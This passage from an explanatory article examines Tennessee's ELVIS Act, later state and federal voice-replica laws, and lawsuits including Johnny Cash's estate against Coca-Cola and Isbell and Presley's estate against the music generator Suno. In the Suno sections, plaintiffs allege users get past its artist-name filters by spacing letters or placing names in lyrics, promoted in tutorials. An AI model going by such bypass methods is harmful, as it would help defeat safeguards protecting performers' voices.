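Rodgers cites three federal trial court decisions, from 2011 to 2015, that cast doubt on Rothman's point that the common law probably covered voices already. They treated Tennessee's common-law right as "coextensive" with the 1984 Act, and the 2011 decision limited both to advertising and soliciting. If those courts were right, the common law would not have covered the fan's free song. Tennessee courts do not have to follow federal judges on state law, so Rothman may still be correct. Rothman also acknowledged that it was an open question whether the common-law right had survived at all.

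Rothman was more concerned about the rest of the act, especially its liability for uses beyond advertising, its liability for providing tools, and its weaker exemptions. Rothman thought the publication claim could cover news reports, documentaries, films and books, and also ordinary people who share recordings online. Billboard also reported that the act would likely bar any unauthorized use, "including in a documentary, song or book."

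The danger to print seems exaggerated. The enacted text in the Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2091* (2024) lists only "voice or likeness" in the publication claim, although Rothman wrote that the claim covers names and photographs, and a voice has to be "a sound in a medium." A newspaper that prints a singer's name, or a biography that quotes a singer, does not publish a voice. Broadcasters and documentary makers have more reason to worry, since they regularly play recordings of real people, often without permission.

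Rothman accepted that the knowledge requirement might prevent the most extreme results. It should protect someone who reposts a clip believing it is genuine or licensed. It does much less for journalists, who know that a politician did not authorize the use of an embarrassing recording. They would have to rely on the exemption for news, which is subject to the First Amendment condition. Rothman expected the scope of the exemptions to stay unclear "for a long time."

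The act also weakened an older protection for the owners and employees of newspapers, broadcasters and other media that carry advertisements. They used to be liable for someone else's unlawful ad only if they knew the use was unauthorized, but now they can also be liable if they "reasonably should have known."

The act's exemption for portrayals of real people helps filmmakers, but tribute acts got only lawmakers' assurance that the act was not meant for cover bands. The knowledge requirement does not protect tribute singers, because they know that the star has not given permission. A live performer could perhaps argue that singing in a bar is not a sound "in a medium," but a recording of the show would be. Joseph Fishman, the law professor who had raised the tribute-band problem, said in the Times story on WRAL TechWire that restricting impersonators was not the bill's purpose, but that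 when a loosely drafted law allows mischief, "mischief tends to follow." He still thought that the bill did "a lot of good."

Tennessee's legislators could have followed New York and Louisiana, which had excluded sound-alike recordings from their definitions of a digital replica, partly to avoid a conflict with federal copyright law. Copyright law overrides state laws that create equivalent rights, and it allows one singer to imitate another's recording as closely as possible. The ELVIS Act has no such exclusion, so it is more open to the argument that federal law overrides part of it. Rothman expected this argument to become an important defense for people who use copyrighted works. The day after the signing, Rothman (2024) warned in *Tennessee Governor Signs ELVIS Act, Greatly Expanding State’s Publicity Statute* that the law's boundaries might not be known "for years to come."

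## What happened to the law after the signing, July 2024 to December 2026

Luke Bryan hoped the ELVIS Act would curb voice clones, and Lee and Mitch Glazier hoped that other states and Congress would follow Tennessee. Legislators elsewhere later passed laws, but the best-known ones take a different approach from Tennessee's.

### Other states

Illinois followed in August 2024, when Governor J. B. Pritzker signed House Bill 4875, which took effect on January 1, 2025. It prohibits knowingly distributing a sound recording or video that contains an unauthorized digital replica of someone. Someone who helps with a violation can also be liable, but only after learning of it. Tennessee bases liability for a tool on the tool's main purpose, so the maker of a general-purpose tool could be liable in Illinois without being liable under Tennessee's tool rule.

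California's governor signed two bills in September 2024. Assembly Bill 1836 lets the heirs of dead celebrities sue over digital replicas in films and sound recordings. Assembly Bill 2602 limits contracts in which performers sign away the right to make digital replicas of them. Neither law helps a living star whose voice is replicated in a fan's free song.

New York widened its law protecting dead performers in December 2025. Isbell, Lowery and colleagues (2026) quote the new wording in their *Class Action Complaint* against the AI music company Suno. It covers an unauthorized replica in a "sound recording" as well as in films and live performances, so heirs could now object to a new song in a dead singer's cloned voice.

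All three states extended their laws beyond advertising, as Tennessee had. But these provisions concern digital replicas, while Tennessee's definition of a voice covers any simulation, including a human singer's imitation.

### Congress and the fight over state AI laws

The federal NO FAKES Act would give everyone a right over digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. Four senators, including Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, published a draft in October 2023, three months before Lee announced his bill, so at least the first version was not modeled on Tennessee's law. They introduced versions in July 2024 and April 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the latest, S. 4591, on June 18, 2026. Congress had not passed it by mid-November, according to *Elvis Presley Enterprises Takes Suno to Court Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (Vermeer, 2026).

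Fowler (2025) called the ELVIS Act a "gold standard" and urged Congress to include its protections in a federal law. Like the Tennessee law, the 2025 version of NO FAKES creates liability for tools, aimed at products designed mainly to replicate a specifically identified person. It also requires online platforms to remove replicas after a complaint, which the ELVIS Act does not.

The 2025 version of the federal bill would also override state claims over digital replicas in expressive works such as songs and films, except claims under state laws that existed by January 2, 2025. Tennessee's act took effect six months before that date, so the exception would cover it. If Congress passed a version without the exception, singers would probably lose Tennessee's publication claim, which does not depend on advertising, when the song was a digital replica, but they could still sue over human imitators.

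The act faced a broader threat in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many of their AI laws for ten years. Blackburn objected that Tennessee needed its protections until Congress passed its own. In late June she and Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate, agreed on a five-year version with an exemption for laws on name and likeness. The exemption covered only laws that did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn soon withdrew her support and moved to strike the whole provision. The Senate agreed on July 1 by 99 votes to 1.

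It is unclear how much of the ELVIS Act the House moratorium would have suspended. The House bill exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable technology, and the act never mentions AI, so a suit over a cloned song might still have been possible. The tool rule seemed more likely to be suspended, since it regulates software directly.

The dispute over state AI laws continued after the Senate vote. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the ELVIS Act stayed in force.

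Vermeer reported that Taylor Swift, Lionel Richie and the Backstreet Boys had looked beyond the ELVIS Act for protection and tried to register trademarks on their voices. Experts expect this approach to face serious difficulties.

### Johnny Cash's estate sues Coca-Cola

The earliest reported suit under the act concerned a human singer, not AI. In November 2025 the trust that controls Johnny Cash's publicity rights sued Coca-Cola in federal court in Nashville over "Go the Distance," a commercial that ran during the college football season. According to Bloomberg Law's *Johnny Cash's Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (2025), the trust alleges that an advertising agency working for Coca-Cola hired a Cash tribute singer to make the ad sound as much like Cash as possible. The Licensing Letter called the suit the first filed under the act and identified the singer as Shawn Barker.

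The facts resemble those of Bette Midler's case against Ford, but Cash's trust can sue under a statute that covers imitations. The trust is also suing under the state's consumer protection law and the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. It wants damages and an order to stop the ad, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Johnny Cash estate hits Coca-Cola with ELVIS Act lawsuit over sound-alike singer*.

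A national soft drink commercial is the standard case for the right of publicity, so this is not quite the threat to a Johnny Cash tribute band that law professor Joseph Fishman had warned about.

Coca-Cola filed its answer on May 8, 2026. The company admitted that the voice in the ad was not Cash's but denied using a "sound-alike singer," according to Music Business Worldwide's *Coca-Cola denies Johnny Cash ‘sound-alike’ claim, disputes infringement in estate lawsuit*. The admission does little harm to Coca-Cola's case and matters less than whether the voice is "readily identifiable and attributable" to Cash, as the definition requires.

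Coca-Cola also argued that the trust has no standing to sue, that the First Amendment protects the ad and that federal law overrides the state claims. A ruling on the last defense could affect other cases, because the court could decide whether the act conflicts with federal copyright law on sound-alike recordings. According to American Songwriter's *Coca-Cola Denies Claims in Johnny Cash Estate Lawsuit*, the company asked Judge Waverly Crenshaw to dismiss the claims permanently and award it attorney fees.

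### Jason Isbell and the name "Jason Isbell"

Suno's service turns a short written request into a finished song, usually with vocals. On August 31, 2026, the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other musicians filed a proposed class action against the company in Boston. Complete Music Update's *Latest Suno lawsuit accuses AI company of violating the publicity rights* (2026) called the suit very different from everything before it, because the musicians did not claim copyright infringement. Another group of musicians had already brought publicity claims against Suno in Illinois in October 2025, though alongside copyright claims.

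The musicians' argument concerns what Suno produces when given only a name. When someone typed only "jason isbell," it returned "Paper Bell," an Americana song with fingerpicked guitar, along with a picture of a paper bell in front of a church. Isbell's lawyers say the vocals imitated his clear voice and country twang. They argue that a name can produce such a result only because Suno's model has stored what makes the musician recognizable, and that Suno is selling access to it.

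Suno says it does not label its training data with artists' names and that its filters block names in prompts. The musicians call the claim about the filters false. They allege that users can get around the filter by putting spaces between the letters of a name, and that marketers paid by Suno have published tutorials showing how, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*.

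Tennessee's law is the basis for only one of the 17 counts in this case, which draw on the laws of more than a dozen states and Puerto Rico. Isbell is the only named plaintiff who lives in Tennessee. The plaintiffs cite the statute under its older name, the Personal Rights Protection Act, and describe it as a ban on using someone's identity "for commercial or advertising purposes," which is the traditional claim with voice added. They don't clearly invoke the new publication claim, although it requires no commercial purpose.

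A good reason for this may be that the publication claim covers a voice or likeness but not a name, and the musicians' theory depends on names. They also say that their case holds even where Suno's songs fall short of the real musician's talent. A poor imitation would be a problem under the publication claim, because a voice that listeners can't identify is not the musician's "voice" as the act defines it.

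The musicians note that Tennessee's tool rule would require proof of "a primary purpose and knowledge," and they list the rule among the issues that might need separate proceedings.

The suit could also affect the licensing deals record companies are making with AI firms. Isbell and colleagues argue that a label's permission to use a recording does not include permission to use the performer's identity. Warner Music seems to have accepted something similar in its November 2025 settlement with Suno, which lets artists and songwriters choose whether new AI songs may use their voices. The ELVIS Act lets a label with an exclusive contract sue over a clone, but that does not mean the label may license one.

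### Elvis Presley's estate sues Suno

On November 6, 2026, Presley's rights holders, including Elvis Presley Enterprises, Authentic Brands Group and Raleigh Music Publishing, sued Suno in federal court in Northern California (The Express Tribune, *Elvis Presley rights holders and Eminem’s publisher sue AI music generator Suno*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, Presley's rights holders had sued Anthropic for $41 million for training its Claude models on 274 songs (Kreps, *Elvis Presley Rightsholders Sue Anthropic for Training on 274 Songs Without Permission*, 2026). The Suno suit also concerns training, but it adds a claim about Presley's voice.

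*Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee’s ELVIS Act* (So, 2026) quotes the plaintiffs as writing that "Suno is the embodiment of why the ELVIS Act was so essentially required." They submitted almost 50 recordings as examples and said that the voice on them was "readily identifiable" as Presley's, using the wording of the act's definition. According to Vermeer, the exhibits include videos of Suno producing the songs, and the plaintiffs say there are "hundreds to thousands more like it."

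They also dispute Suno's account of its filters. They allege that as recently as October, putting Presley's name in the lyrics was enough to make Suno imitate him, according to *엘비스 측 “수노 이름 차단은 명백한 허위”…가사에 이름만 넣어도 목소리 복제된다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report that draws on Billboard. If so, a filter that checks only the song's description would miss the name in the lyrics.

Besides the ELVIS Act claim, the plaintiffs allege that Suno violated Tennessee's common-law right of publicity and infringed the copyrights in 859 works. They also accuse Suno of evading technical copy protection and of removing or altering copyright information. They want damages, an injunction, the destruction of unauthorized copies, including those in datasets, and a full record of the training data.

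Most of the potential money is in the copyright claims. Presley's lawyers filed a separate suit against Suno on the same day for Eight Mile Style, which publishes Eminem's songs, and 송 reports that they put its damages at $150,000 per song. At that rate, 859 works would come to about $129 million. Under the ELVIS Act, the plaintiffs would have to prove their losses and Suno's profits from the imitation, and those profits would be hard to calculate because people use Suno to make all sorts of music.

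In response, Suno told Henderson (2026), in *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*, "We do not allow prompts for specific artists' names and songs." The company added that outside companies help it screen uploaded audio and lyrics, and that it was still strengthening its safeguards. In Isbell's case, according to 송, Suno has denied the allegations and argued that asking for a song in the style of a particular artist is not illegal. The ELVIS Act protects a voice and not a style, so Suno's argument is correct under that law, but it would not excuse a song in a recognizable copy of Presley's voice.

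Vermeer said the estate was relying on a law "tested in court." That description seems premature, because the latest reported step in the Cash case was Coca-Cola's answer, and the company's denials do not settle what the statute means.

### Does the act cover a general music generator?

The tool rule looks like the obvious one to use against an AI company, but after the bill was filed, legislators narrowed it to tools made mainly to imitate one particular person. Suno can also make sea shanties and advertising jingles, so imitating Presley is hardly its main purpose, even if it does so perfectly on request. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in April 2024 that the rule was "squarely targeted" at those responsible for any AI platform that lets users create audio tracks, but the firm was quoting the bill as filed.

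Proskauer's *The King Is Back in the Digital Era* treated the question as open for general-purpose tools. It suggested that some litigants might look to the purposes a developer explicitly advertises, while others might insist that a tool must exist solely to break the law. The first reading gives plaintiffs a better chance. Suno advertises original music, but if it paid marketers to teach people how to imitate named artists, as Isbell's lawyers allege, a court might count those tutorials as advertising too. The plaintiffs would still have to show that imitation was a primary purpose of the tool and not just a popular feature.

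They could instead argue that a court should look at each request separately, so that when a user types "Elvis," the service's function at that moment is to produce Elvis's voice. But under that reading, almost any capable generator would count as a tool for cloning whoever the user named. The word "primary" would exclude very little, and the legislators' decision to narrow the rule would have little effect.

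The publication claim, which concerns knowingly making an unauthorized voice available to the public, fits better. The service's main purpose is irrelevant to it, and the estate's recordings are good evidence because a jury can listen to them. Vermeer made a similar point when comparing the two suits, since Isbell's depends on a theory about what the model has stored.

The publication claim is also difficult, because delivering a song to the one user who requested it may not make a voice available "to the public." The claim would be easier to apply to songs that Suno hosts on pages anyone can open. Suno might also argue that the user, not the company, published the song, an argument similar to the one CCIA made to legislators in 2024. If the estate's own lawyers typed the prompts, Suno could object that the rights holders had requested the songs they were suing over.

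Knowledge may be the hardest part to prove. Suno surely knows that it has no license for Presley's voice, but it may not know that a particular song, made automatically in a few seconds, sounds like him. A filter for artists' names helps Suno by suggesting that it was trying to prevent imitations, but it can also hurt, since a company that blocks the name "Elvis" presumably knows what users would get by typing it. Complaints from rights holders would make it harder for Suno to claim ignorance about later songs.

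Presley's estate probably relies on Tennessee law in the California court because he lived in Memphis when he died. The choice of court also matters because federal judges in California must follow the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that decided Midler's case and a later one brought by Tom Waits over a corn chip commercial. Isbell and colleagues cite both decisions because they allowed singers to sue over imitations despite federal copyright law. But both cases concerned advertisements. A claim against a song that isn't used in an advertisement comes closer to regulating music itself, which copyright law governs, so the estate can't be sure that the precedents will protect its claim.

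The Ninth Circuit has been less favorable to plaintiffs on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. It held in 2007 that this protection extends to claims under state publicity laws. Suno could cite that ruling, but it would struggle to argue that the songs are someone else's content, because its own model generates them.

A judge in another case against Suno has already dismissed a Tennessee claim without deciding whether copyright law overrides it. The musicians had sued under the state's consumer protection law, and Suno argued that federal law barred the claim. According to Densen and Kahn (2026), in *Justice v. Suno*, the musicians replied that they had cited the wrong law by mistake. The judge dismissed the claim because they had not defended it.
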